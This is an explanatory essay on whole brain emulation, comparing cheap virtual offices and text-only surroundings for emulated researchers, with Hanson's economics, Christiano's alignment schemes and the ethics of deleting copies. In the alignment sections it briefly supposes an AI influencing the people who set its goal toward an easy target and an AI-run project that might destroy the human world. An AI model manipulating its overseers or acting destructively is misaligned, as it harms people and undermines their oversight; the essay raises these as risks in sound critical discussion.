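# Cheap virtual offices and text-only surroundings for emulated researchers

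## What an emulated researcher would need besides a brain

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's brain as software. Technicians would scan the brain in fine detail, work out how its cells connect and respond, and build a computer model that, when run, thinks and behaves as that person would. The running model is called an emulation. Because anyone who held the file could copy it, pause it or change its speed, some writers on economics and on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) imagine large numbers of emulated scientists working inside computers. Some of these writers picture a virtual office that costs little to run, and others little more than a text terminal. Critics reply that such surroundings would damage the emulations' minds. The choice would fall to the operator, who pays for the hardware and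 decides what an emulation perceives and how long it runs.

An emulation differs from a simulation. In the usage of Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes behind them. They put this in symbols. A system has a state x(t), receives an input I and gives an output O(t):

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

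A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if both follow the same internal rule, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

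As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain. Researchers are working on roundworms, larval zebrafish, fruit flies and single regions of the mouse brain, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. Schons finds in *Building Brains on a Computer* that no existing model combines the parts he considers essential: a wiring diagram, hormones and some non-neuronal cells, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use.

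The latest news does not change this. In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, and hobbyists soon demonstrated fly models playing video games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) found that most of the demonstrations with traceable source code did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Two newer projects are called "digital twins", but neither is an emulation, because neither copies the mechanism of an individual brain. Stanford plans to train an AI model on scans of roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). A startup had an AI system learn over three nights to predict the responses of one live mouse, according to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体*.

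### Once round the loop

The formula above also shows why a brain model is incomplete by itself. The next state depends on the input as well as the present state, so the operator has to supply some input at every step, even if it is only a string of zeros. Sandberg and Bostrom do not think early emulations would need a full set of senses or a natural-feeling body. In the short term, they think a body and a world matter only insofar as they keep the brain functioning, but over longer periods embodiment and communication become important, especially for human minds.

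Suppose an emulated researcher presses a key. The emulated brain sends out motor signals, and the body model, the software that stands in for the researcher's body, turns them into muscle contractions or directly into finger movement. The environment model, which tracks the room and the objects in it, calculates that the finger has pushed the key down and that a letter has appeared on the screen. The body model then converts these results into nerve signals for the pressure at the fingertip, the new angle of the joint, the click of the key and the shape on the retina. The brain model's state changes in response to these signals, and the cycle repeats. If the brain model runs slowly, the environment model has to slow down to match.

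The brain responds to blood sugar, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and perhaps immune signals as well as to what it senses in the virtual room, so the body model has to provide at least a plausible version of these. The body model and the environment model together make up the emulation's surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom consider the environment model the most convenient place for contact with the outside world, since a message can appear on a virtual screen or sheet of paper.

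An emulated brain might have trouble controlling its simulated body at first. Some learned control of movement is stored in the spinal cord, so a scan of the brain alone would lose it. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a generic cord might adapt to the emulated brain, but perhaps only over subjective months, as in rehabilitation after an injury. The simulated body would be essentially paralysed in the meantime. Scanning the person's own cord would add very little work, because it has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain. Even so, they warn that new emulations may need time and effort to learn to use unfamiliar bodies. An operator could save the emulation after this period and start every later copy from that point, so later copies would largely avoid the delay.

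A rough version of the loop already runs for a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model of about 140,000 neurons joined to a virtual body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons. The software calculates the brain's response, reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands to the body, and translates their activity into instructions such as walking forward or grooming. It then simulates 15 milliseconds of movement and returns the new sensations to the brain. The virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and eats.

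The brain model controls less of the simulated fly's behaviour than a viewer would assume. The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that pre-trained controllers in the body model do the actual walking and grooming. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements, and Eon's system includes none of them. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. The brain model itself also relies heavily on assumptions. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) explains that the wiring map supplies only which neurons connect and how many contacts they share, and that the modellers gave every neuron the same threshold and time constants.

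An operator would face the same choice with the emulated researcher's keyboard. They could model the fingers, tendons and keys, or use less computation by converting the motor signals for typing straight into letters. The second option requires someone to decide which signals stand for which letters. Eon Systems treats this kind of mapping as a central difficulty, and its engineers set the mapping for their fly by hand. The fly model can't show whether poor surroundings would harm an emulated researcher, because it largely omits learning, hormones and states such as hunger, and so could hardly deteriorate even if a real animal would.

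### Adequate and convincing surroundings

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish adequate from convincing models of both the body and the environment. An adequate body model gives the emulation enough of the right kind of information to function and act. A convincing one feels nearly or wholly like the original body. An adequate environment model gives the brain enough input to activate it and let it interact, so that others can evaluate its state and function. A convincing one would be hard or impossible for the emulated person to tell from reality.

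A room can be convincing without being exact. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that plausibility matters more than accuracy, and they cite evidence that people accept a 20 percent change in an object's length when their attention is elsewhere and a 3 percent change when they are looking at it. "Convincing" describes the quality of the signals, so an office can be convincing even if the emulated researcher knows it is software.

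The adequate standard is much lower, and it suits engineers testing whether their emulation works. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that game engines and virtual worlds such as Second Life probably already met it, although these covered only sight and sound. But surroundings good enough for a test of memory and speech might be a poor place to spend two years on a proof, and they connect convincing environments with long-term mental well-being. Neither standard covers what a person needs to do good research for a long time.

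### Four levels of provision

An operator could give an emulated researcher surroundings as rich as the physical world, almost none, or anything in between. Four levels are enough to compare the arguments.

| Level | Sight | Hearing | Touch | Sense of the body | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing surroundings | Scenes hard to tell from physical ones | Voices, echoes and the sounds objects make | Pressure, texture, vibration, warmth | Close to the original body, including breath and appetite | People met face to face |
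| Game-quality office with a simple body | A rendered room, a window, colleagues as animated figures | Voices and stock sounds | Contact with floor, chair and keys | Limbs and balance, little from inside the body | Colleagues in the room, with coarse faces and gestures |
| Bare room with a terminal | A few plain surfaces and a screen | Keystrokes and a constant background | Chair and keys | A seated body that can type | Messages on the screen |
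| Text-only surroundings | Words against darkness | Silence | None, or a constant signal | A constant signal, as of a body at rest | Correspondents, in writing |

The two upper levels differ most in touch. A convincing model has to calculate the forces on the skin, the vibration as a finger slides over a surface, and the way soft things give under pressure. An office built in a game engine has none of this until the operator adds a body model that at least registers contact. Sandberg and Bostrom suspect that convincing food needs especially detailed physics inside the mouth, so an office with simpler physics would probably lack it, and the operator would have to decide how to handle the researcher's hunger.

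The sense of the body depends much less on the room. Signals about limb position come from stretch receptors in muscles and tendons, and the body model generates these signals internally. Balance comes from the inner ear, which Sandberg and Bostrom consider relatively simple to model. An operator could therefore put a convincing body in a bare room, or a crude body in a detailed landscape. The table matches the quality of the body to that of the surroundings because an operator who wants to save money has a reason to cut both. A few omissions might even be welcome, since Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulation may not need pain from simulated inflammation.

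An emulated researcher would also need company, which rendering can't supply. A colleague has to be another emulation, a person outside, or an AI system that can hold a conversation. An operator could therefore harm a researcher through loneliness even in a convincing virtual country house, or through dull surroundings even if the researcher corresponds with a hundred people.

### Two meanings of "text-only"

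Proposals for emulated researchers who work "through text" can mean two different things. The first is a text channel, in which text is the only link between the emulation and the outside world. This restricts communication, but the emulation might still live in a house with a garden and have friends to dinner. The operator would have to generate all of that, including every leaf and voice, so a text channel saves almost no rendering.

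In the second arrangement, text-only surroundings, text is nearly all that the emulation perceives. This does produce savings, because there is no house or garden to simulate. Text-only surroundings more or less imply a text channel, but a text channel can be combined with surroundings of any quality. Evidence that people collaborate well in writing would therefore support the text channel, but it would not show that a person could manage with nothing but writing to perceive.

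Even in text-only surroundings, an emulated researcher would need text converted into neural signals. Words reach the brain as patterns of activity from the eyes, the ears or, for readers of Braille, the fingertips, so the body model would have to present each sentence in one of those forms. Sandberg and Bostrom mention feeding signals directly into the brain model instead, but those neural signals would still have to be in a form the model could interpret.

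The emulation also needs visual input for the space around the words, even if that space is dark, because darkness is itself a pattern of nerve activity. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* reports that in the dark, On parasol cells, one class of output cell in the primate retina, fire less than 0.5 impulses a second, while Off parasol cells fire about 20. An operator who wanted the emulation to see plain darkness would have to reproduce that pattern, which would take little computation because it contains no scene or lighting.

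Many people who lose their sight experience hallucinations, including flashes and flickering lights. *Origins of spontaneous activity in the degenerating retina* traces some of these to the eye, where output cells fire more than usual even as the light-sensitive cells fail. In a mouse with a degenerating retina, experimenters found rhythmic activity in the visual parts of the brain, and it disappeared when they starved the eye of oxygen. A brain that receives abnormal signals from the eye may therefore see lights where an engineer expected blackness. Neither source settles what a human brain would experience if the optic nerve sent no signals at all, or if signals from the skin and joints stopped too.

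A careful operator could avoid that uncertainty at little expense by sending the signals of a healthy body at rest in a dark, quiet place. It is much less clear whether a person could think well there for an afternoon or a year. The bare room and the game-quality office raise the same doubt, though less strongly. An operator would need to know how little they can provide before the mind or its work suffers.

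## The case for cheap virtual offices

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* (2016, revised 2018) that a virtual office of roughly video-game quality would be good enough for the great majority of jobs, and would cost very little compared with the emulated brain working in it. He assumes that brain emulations ("ems") are cheap to make, and uses standard results from economics and other fields to predict how they would live.

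### An economy of copied workers

In this scenario, employers scan a few exceptionally productive people and copy them in huge numbers. *Book Review*, an essay on Hanson's book, gives the example of a company that fills a thousand programming jobs by copying one very good programmer a thousand times. Every other company can do the same, so the supply of labour is practically unlimited, and competition pushes wages down towards the cost of renting the hardware. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of that cost, including utilities, once employers have about 1,000 scanned people to choose from and about 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds.

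Some emulations would use robot bodies to assemble or clean things, but Hanson told Gizmodo that most would do desk jobs, such as engineering or finance, in virtual reality offices. He imagines them working perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Many would be spurs, copies made for a short task and then ended or retired, so they would spend only a few hours in the office.

The cost of the office matters because wages are low. Hardware is a large part of what a worker costs, so an employer who spends noticeably more on it without getting more work will lose business to rivals who don't.

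Hanson also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, leaving plenty of demand for emulated workers. This assumption looks much less likely in 2026 than it did in 2016, although Hanson still described an economy of long hours and subsistence wages in *What if Cheap Emulations?* (2023). His argument about offices doesn't depend on this forecast, because it applies to any emulation that somebody wants to employ, including a single researcher.

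### Why a workable office should be cheap

A person wearing a headset still feels its weight, their chair and perhaps a draught from the window, which remind them that the virtual world isn't real. An emulation need not have any such reminders, because all its sensations come from the operator's software. Hanson concludes that emulations are easier to immerse fully in a virtual world than living humans are.

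He then argues that the office needs less computing power than the brain. His main evidence is that people are already comfortable and moderately productive in video games, which use vastly less computing power than he expects a human-speed emulation to use. Running the emulation faster should not change the comparison much. A typical emulation in his scenario runs at about a thousand times human speed, so its brain needs about a thousand times as much computing power. Its office also has to update a thousand times as often, so the office's share of the total stays about the same.

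Hanson concedes that, for many familiar places, surroundings that an emulation could not tell from reality even on careful inspection may take many times as much computing power as the brain itself. Suppose an emulated researcher examines a sugar cube under a magnifying glass and then drops it in a cup of tea. To be convincing, the environment model would have to calculate the facets of the crystals, the bubbles, the crumbling edges and the taste. A simpler model could show a white cube that shrinks. Hanson therefore gives up the most demanding kind of convincing surroundings and defends something closer to the game-quality office. He even lists "cartoonish" among the words for the world that emulations would see.

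He expects emulations to spend their leisure in virtual places of great comfort and beauty, and to work in plainer offices, partly because a workplace shouldn't be too distracting. A small user study gives this some support. Fifteen people did a logic task in a dark virtual room, an empty one and a furnished one, and their measured performance did not differ significantly. They found the furnished room attractive but more distracting, and felt calmest in the empty one. The study tested only one kind of task, and it can't show how they would feel about the empty room after a month.

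Colleagues in Hanson's virtual offices could also see the same room differently. Each could decorate it to their own taste, label objects or look through walls, as long as they agreed on basics such as where everyone was standing. These features would take little computing power because they don't require detailed physics.

Company can be expensive even when the room is cheap. Hanson thinks that active, intelligent background characters would usually be prohibitively expensive. In his scenario, employers copy whole teams of emulated workers together, and the members mostly socialise with one another. A researcher working alone would have no such team. If the operator supplied a full-time companion who did no other work, and that companion was another emulation running at the same speed, the hardware bill would roughly double.

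Surroundings that take a lot of computation might still be practical if that computation were spread across many copies. *Book Review* describes a worker who spends every day on holiday. Each morning the employer makes a thousand copies, has them work for 24 hours and then deletes them. Every copy starts the day remembering a life of constant holiday. If simulating a convincing beach took a hundred times as much computation as running the worker's brain, one day on the beach, divided among a thousand copies, would add only a tenth of a day's brain computation to each. This would help much less with a researcher who had to stay on one problem for two years, since the same copy would have to rely on the memory of an increasingly distant holiday.

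### Huts and mansions

In an online discussion with readers, Hanson added that what makes a physical home luxurious or squalid has little to do with the cost of simulating it. He wrote that a dirty, smelly hut is just as expensive to simulate as a vast mansion. A physical mansion costs more because it takes more land, materials and labour. In a virtual building, a marble floor is no harder to display than a muddy one, which may also need a simulated smell.

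One reader objected that a mansion has dozens or hundreds of rooms. The reply was that the computer has to simulate in detail only the room an emulation is in. Other readers pointed out that people can see from one room into another, and joked that future mansions would need winding passages to block the view. Somebody would also have to design all the rooms and keep them available, and even the most expensive video games can include only so much.

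These objections narrow the claim but don't defeat it. Any number of emulations can use copies of the same mansion, so the design cost for each could be tiny. The view is a harder problem, because a ballroom with tall windows over a park puts far more in sight at once than a windowless hut, and the computer has to draw whatever is in sight. The claim that the mansion and the hut cost the same is therefore most plausible when the mansion's doors and curtains are closed.

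Hanson told the same readers that an employer might pay an extra 0.1% of the cost of computing the brain for better virtual reality if this raised productivity by more than 0.1%. That is about 43 seconds of a 12-hour working day, so a steadier light or a more comfortable chair could be worth the extra 0.1% if it saved an emulated researcher a minute of irritation a day. The employer wouldn't need to be kind to pay for it, so the argument has some force in a very competitive economy. By the same reasoning, the employer would have no reason to pay for comforts that don't affect the work.

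Another reader worried that if fine detail is what costs money, poorer emulations will live in versions of these mansions that look, feel, sound and smell slightly wrong, in an unpleasant way. Hanson agreed that anything is expensive to simulate in very high detail, but he thought it was far from clear that the level of detail available for, say, 0.1% of the cost of a brain would usually be unpleasant or disturbing. The reader conceded and said their intuitions had been influenced by the opening of *Permutation City*, Greg Egan's novel in which emulated people keep killing themselves.

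A novel is poor evidence, so the reader had reason to reconsider. But Hanson's reply shows only that the objection is unproven. He gave no evidence that the available detail would be pleasant, and he could hardly have had any, because nobody has lived in surroundings where touch, smell and the sense of the body all come from a model that uses little computing power.

James Hughes made a broader complaint about an earlier version of the scenario, which he and Hanson debated by email in 2006. In the published exchange, Hughes described the scenario as "universal immiseration, but this time in the Matrix." Hanson replies in his book that emulations would be poor only in the sense that their wages would barely cover their running costs. They need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime, because the operator can leave these out.

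This answer works well for pains that the operator can omit, but less well for things that the emulation would want. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said that emulations would have mostly the same range of desires as humans, even where those desires no longer served a function. For example, an emulated researcher may still look forward to lunch without needing to eat.

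### Sending lines instead of pixels

Hanson suggests a way to further reduce the computation a virtual office needs. Normally, the environment model would calculate the light falling on each point of the emulated retina, and the emulated visual system would then work out the lines and areas in the scene. Hanson proposes that an operator might instead send "those lines and areas to the appropriate emulated neurons". A door frame, for example, could reach the brain as a few long edges instead of many thousands of points of light.

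This could avoid calculating the colour and brightness of every point, and perhaps some of the computation for the emulated eye. The software would still have to calculate where the edges were and keep updating their positions, because people move their eyes several times a second and each movement changes where the door frame falls in the field of view.

The operator would also need to know which neurons in this particular brain respond to an upright edge at a given spot, and what pattern of firing to give them. A scan records cells and connections, but not what each cell represents. Eon Systems' engineers had to set a much simpler mapping by hand for their virtual fly. With an emulated person, the operator could start with ordinary pixels, show the researcher thousands of test patterns, and record which cells responded. Recording would be far easier than in a living brain because every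 cell's activity would already be in the computer. Later copies of the researcher could reuse the map, at least until learning had changed their brains too much.

Even a good map of the neurons for lines and areas would omit the signals from the eye that help control the pupils, the direction of gaze and the body clock. An operator would have to supply those signals separately or risk disturbing functions that have no obvious connection to seeing the office.

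The proposal is in tension with Hanson's assumption that brains will remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an emulation beyond a limited set of adjustments. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because he says only that the shortcut may become possible, and scientists understand the early stages of vision better than most of the brain. But an operator who wanted to send the feel of a fountain pen, or the impression that a colleague was annoyed, would need much deeper knowledge. Hanson's main argument doesn't need the shortcut, since the video games he relies on already draw their scenes pixel by pixel.

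### How far the video-game comparison goes

People can concentrate for hours on video games whose scenes are much simpler than the physical world. Players recognise a room from rough shapes, ignore repeated textures and cooperate with teammates whose faces are crudely drawn. This is useful evidence for Hanson's argument, especially about sight and sound.

However, players keep their own bodies. While exploring a virtual castle, they still sit in a real chair, breathe real air, and can scratch an itch or drink some tea. The game designer doesn't have to simulate any of this, but an emulation's operator has to compute it or leave it out. Games are therefore a poor guide to how much computation a whole virtual body would need, or to how someone would feel with a crude one.

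Players can also turn the game off when they feel bored or queasy, so those who play for long hours mostly enjoy it. An emulation can leave the office only if the operator has provided somewhere else to go. In Hanson's scenario, employers choose whom to copy, so they could partly solve this problem by choosing people who like virtual offices. That might work well for common office jobs, but an operator who needs one of the few people able to solve a particular problem has less choice, and that person may hate virtual offices.

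*Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar et al., 2022) compared work in virtual reality with work in a physical environment. The 16 participants spent eight hours a day in virtual reality for five days, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Working in VR leads to more frustration and task load*. They rated their workload as significantly higher in virtual reality, and two people dropped out on the first day because of migraine, nausea and anxiety. Fortune (2022) reports that frustration rose by 42% and that participants' self-rated productivity fell by 16%. After 45 minutes of intense work, one participant had a headache that lasted three hours.

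An emulation would escape some of these problems. It would have no headset pressing on its face, and the operator could match its inner-ear signals to the movement it saw, which should remove one common cause of nausea. Biener and colleagues also acknowledged that they had not used the best or most comfortable equipment. But their participants had real bodies throughout and knew that the experiment would end after a week. The results can't give a reliable estimate for an emulation, but they show that comfort during a game may not carry over to a week of office work.

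They also give a sense of scale for Hanson's spending rule. If a crude office reduced an emulated researcher's output by even a hundredth of the 16% that these participants reported, the loss would be 0.16%. An employer who noticed the loss and could prevent it by spending an extra 0.1% on the surroundings would have good reason to do so.

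## The case for researchers who work through text alone

Hanson defends a plain virtual office, but an operator could go further and remove the office, leaving the researcher with only text. The idea of an emulated thinker at a terminal comes mostly from AI alignment, where several writers have imagined a person, or many copies of one, thinking on behalf of everyone else.

### A person whose conclusions define a goal

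If designers are building an AI that will pursue exactly the goal they give it, and they can't write down everything that people value, they could instead write down a procedure for working it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, Sandberg's co-author, calls this approach indirect normativity. *A formalization of indirect normativity*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), gives a precise version of it. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

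Christiano and his readers discussed the details in a 2012 thread, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*. The definition's two main ingredients are H, a mathematical description of one person's brain, and T, an idealised computer with unlimited power. The designers supply measurements of the brain, and H is a model that explains them. The definition describes what would happen if the person sat at a terminal connected to T and thought for as long as they needed. They could write programs, simulate other minds, or simulate the AI and watch how it reasons. The process ends with a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

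The AI doesn't have to calculate the number exactly. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but very hard to compute. The AI could still reason that the person would probably disapprove of torture, and avoid torturing anyone, without anyone having to run the person. One reader worried that the AI might in practice need to do the calculation, and might consume the universe's resources doing it. In that case the hypothetical person would become a real emulation, with real surroundings.

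Another reader suggested that someone locked in a box for life to settle an obvious moral question might become resentful, develop a mental illness after ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that this overlooks the unlimited computer, and that one of the first things the person would do with it is build an extremely pleasant place to work. They could also create company from copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

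This is a text channel at most, and the surroundings could be as rich as the person liked. The narrow link makes the definition precise. Christiano pointed out that designers can specify the computer as a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with an input tape, or as a version of the Python programming language with unlimited memory. An exact description of a whole world would be much harder to write. Saving resources can't be the motive, because T is imaginary and giving the person a garden would use none. A reader added that the process should also be isolated from the AI, taking no input from it, because an AI that could influence the people who choose its goal might push them towards one that was easy to satisfy.

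Christiano's answer about pleasant surroundings has difficulties. The person would start from scratch, and small early choices about their world could affect their later conclusions. They might create an attractive companion and put off the problem indefinitely. Another reader thought it was far too hard for one person to found a productive society of emulations while keeping everyone's values from drifting. These objections concern someone with too much control over their surroundings, whereas an emulation in text-only surroundings would have almost none.

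A different part of Christiano's early scheme looks closer to a text-only arrangement. In *What is paul-boxing?*, he describes putting a human in a box and adopting the simplest model that fits their recorded inputs and outputs. A comment in *Superintelligence 22* points out that if the person can respond only through a typing board, and the modellers ignore everything else, the model has much less behaviour to match. But the commenter warned that the best predictor might be a brain-like model with something like adrenal glands, which would mean modelling parts of the body that the typing board was supposed to make irrelevant. Christiano later said that the box was never necessary, and he considered it more important to ask what a person would conclude in a "favorable" environment.

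### Many short answers instead of one long thought

Christiano's later scheme, HCH (short for "Humans Consulting HCH"), breaks the long deliberation into short pieces. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which he first published in 2016, defines it through a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

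A reader gave an example of how this could be useful. Hugh receives a mathematical conjecture he can't prove, but he sees that it would follow from three smaller results, A, B and C. He sends each to the machine. The copy of Hugh working on A can't prove it either, so he splits it into three parts, and the copy who receives one of these finds a short proof. The copies pass their proofs back up the tree until the first Hugh can combine them. If every copy passed on the question unchanged, nobody would answer it.

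Christiano valued HCH because it is easy to specify very precisely, and he called it the best way he knew to define a person's "enlightened judgment". He doesn't say what Hugh, the human in HCH, sees while he works. Each copy of Hugh receives little information, just a question and some answers to his own questions. In one reader's formal version, each human has a fixed time to think, such as an hour, and is frozen while waiting for an answer, so he can't get bored during the wait.

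Another reader suggested ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to ask. That tree would contain 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10^9 people, or about 1.1 billion, who would do about three million years of thinking in total. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass each other pointers to material too large to send directly. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus.

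Nobody would build the full tree from emulations. Christiano's practical versions replace the copies with an algorithm that predicts what the human would say, or with a system that learns to produce answers the human would rate highly. He acknowledged that these versions could be no more capable than the algorithm they relied on. Because they avoid running most of the people, they save far more computation than smaller virtual rooms would.

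### Emulated alignment teams

Other proposals would put emulated researchers to work on alignment directly. In the 2012 thread, a reader suggested using an advanced AI to run an alignment project staffed by emulations before ordinary brain emulation became available. After N steps of computation, the AI would hand control to the program the team had produced. The reader didn't give a value for N or describe the team's surroundings, except to say that the AI would care about simulating their environment. The AI would not care about anyone outside, and the reader conceded that it might destroy the rest of the human world in the meantime.

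*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* mentions a suggestion to run simulated thinkers for centuries of subjective time until they agree on the nature of consciousness. It criticizes such schemes for handing the hard work to emulations without specifying a method. A critic in the earlier thread compared the idea to building a city on the moon devoted to solving global warming.

The most detailed description of such work is fictional. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, an emulation built from the scans of thousands of volunteers. Her owners find that running her while she sleeps is expensive and that her performance falls drastically after about a hundred subjective years without a reset, so they keep returning her to earlier, more productive states. For research, they develop a way for her to split a problem among copies who exist just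 long enough to solve one part and report the solution. Bradley and Saad tell this story as a warning. The company saves on hardware by cutting out sleep and old age, but it still places Emma in elaborate virtual situations to test her.

None of these proposals includes text-only surroundings as a way to save computing power, so anyone defending such surroundings on that ground has to build the argument from other material.

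### The strongest case for text

Much research already consists of reading and writing. A mathematician, programmer or alignment theorist can receive a problem in writing, read the relevant papers, send questions to colleagues and return a proof or a program. If an emulated researcher needs experiments, people or robots outside the emulation could carry them out and report the results. Diagrams are a problem for a text-only setup, but a screen that also shows simple figures would take very little more computation.

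Writing also suits a mind that runs faster than its correspondents. If an emulation ran at a thousand times human speed, as in Hanson's scenario, a colleague's ten-second spoken remark would last almost three subjective hours. A written reply that took an hour to arrive would feel like a wait of about six weeks, but the operator could pause the emulation until it came. An ordinary network could easily deliver text as fast as the emulation could read it. A person who reads 250 words a minute takes in about 25 characters a second, so the emulation would need about 25,000.

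A text channel would also give the operator a complete record of the messages in each direction. Reviewers could check a message before it was sent, and could ask a second copy of the researcher the same question to see whether it agreed. This would be useful if the operator worried that outsiders might manipulate the researcher, or that the researcher might try to manipulate outsiders.

But these are arguments for a text channel, and a researcher could have all these advantages while living in a virtual house with a garden. Defending text-only surroundings requires showing that the researcher can do without the house, and the best argument for that is that they wouldn't be there long enough to need it.

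### Spurs and the fresh start

In Hanson's scenario, spurs are copies of a worker made for a short task and then ended or retired. Retirement usually means living on at a much slower and cheaper speed. The original worker has no memory of the task and won't know what the copy did unless it left a report.

An operator could prepare a researcher for this. The researcher would sleep well, eat a good breakfast in convincing surroundings, and read the background to the problem. The operator would then save the emulation's state and start every spur from it. Each spur would arrive in text-only surroundings feeling fresh, with recent memories of company and daylight, and would finish within a few hours. As with the day on the beach, a thousand spurs could share the cost of the preparation.

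On this view, the harm from text-only surroundings depends on how long each run lasts. If monotony takes days to affect a person, a spur that works for three hours stops before then. Resetting the emulation removes tiredness, boredom and any damage that had begun to accumulate, so the next spur starts from the same rested state. The argument is strong for self-contained jobs, such as checking a proof, looking for an error in code, or giving an opinion on a draft.

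Text-only work depends on the first few minutes going well. A person suddenly in darkness, with a constant signal in place of bodily sensation, might panic at once, and every spur started from the same state would probably panic too. An operator could test this with one copy before starting the rest. If the experience were merely unpleasant, resetting would only stop it from growing worse within a single run, and every spur would still go through it.

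### What a restart loses

Deep research can rarely be finished in a morning. Someone who has worked on a proof for two years remembers which approaches failed and has a sense of which ones nearly worked, but may be unable to explain why one lemma seems promising and another seems likely to mislead. A spur's written results can't include understanding that the spur doesn't know it has.

Notes also take time to read. Suppose each spur works for eight hours and leaves notes that take ten minutes to read. After 48 spurs, reading all the notes would take the full eight hours, and the next spur would have no time to add anything. Summaries would postpone the problem, but someone would have to decide what to leave out before knowing what would matter. The reader who doubted that anyone could master calculus in a day made a similar objection to HCH.

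Spurs also lose time by repeating work. If every spur spends its first hour remembering the problem and trying the obvious approach, an eight-hour run wastes an eighth of its time, and a one-hour run achieves nothing. The operator could save the emulation again after that hour and start later copies from there. This would work well for a thousand parallel copies, although they would all share any mistake the researcher made in that hour. In HCH, too, copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

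The operator could preserve the tacit understanding as well by saving the most successful copy each evening and starting from it the next day. But the copy would keep its boredom and loneliness along with its insights, because all of these are changes in the same brain. After two years of this, the researcher would have spent two years in text-only surroundings, even if the operator counted each day as a separate run. And since people consolidate memories partly during sleep, the operator would probably have to simulate sleep too.

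As a compromise, the operator could give the researcher text-only surroundings during working hours and better ones for evenings and rest. This would preserve continuity, and it resembles how many people work in dull offices. But it would give up much of the saving, because with a 12-hour working day the operator would still have to provide the better surroundings for the other 12 hours, minus the time asleep.

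### Whether ending a copy wrongs anyone

Spurs raise a moral problem even if they feel well. Defenders can say that the person survives in the saved state, so ending a spur after an hour is like losing an hour of memory, which people accept when they have a sedative before surgery. Bradley and Saad allow that a person may survive some kinds of memory erasure, and even some kinds of splitting. They think deleting a whole copy is different, because nothing of that particular person remains. On their view, Emma's owners plausibly destroy many distinct people.

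The comparison with a lost hour depends largely on whether someone's survival requires their own stream of experience to continue, or only that someone sufficiently like them lives on. Philosophers disagree about this, and brain emulation would not settle it. The comparison is most plausible when the spur has lived for an hour, and much weaker after two years, when the spur has its own friendships and a half-finished proof.

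An operator might say that ending a copy is kinder than leaving it in a bad situation. Bradley and Saad consider this the most promising defence of Emma's owners against the charge of wrongful destruction, but point out that it can't be part of a complete defence, because in making it the owners admit that they have harmed her in other ways. An operator of text-only surroundings would face the same difficulty, since they could hardly argue both that a short run does no harm and that ending it is a mercy.

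The good breakfast wouldn't necessarily make up for the ending, either. Bradley and Saad argue that benefits to one individual don't compensate for wrongs to another, just as a thief can't repay a victim by giving a present to a stranger. If each spur is a separate person, most of the life it remembers, including the breakfast, happened to someone else.

The operator could spend money to avoid some of these objections. It could retire spurs instead of ending them. If the computing power a spur needs falls in proportion to its speed, a thousand retired spurs running at a thousandth of full speed would together need as much as one researcher at full speed, plus memory. The operator could also store the paused copies, but a promise to resume them someday would be worth little if nobody planned to pay for it.

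Consent would help too. In the story, Emma is most productive at some tasks when she believes she has just returned from a holiday, and Bradley and Saad list deception among the wrongs done to her. A volunteer would be in a better position if they understood the whole arrangement before the scan and their copies remembered agreeing to it. The operator would still have to decide what to do when a spur changed its mind.

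### Whether the work would need a human mind

A simpler objection is that, as of 2026, AI systems already read papers, write programs and do some research tasks through text, without needing a virtual body or sleep. An early emulation would probably cost far more per hour than hiring the person it was copied from, let alone using an AI system. A faithful emulation would also have to copy many brain functions that are no use in a proof, such as regulating breathing and keeping the body upright. If the operator only wants the proof, text-only surroundings would save little compared with the cost of running the emulation.

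A longer timeline doesn't weaken the objection much, because AI systems would probably keep improving while people learned to emulate brains. Advocates of emulated researchers therefore need a reason to prefer a human mind even when an AI could do the same work for less.

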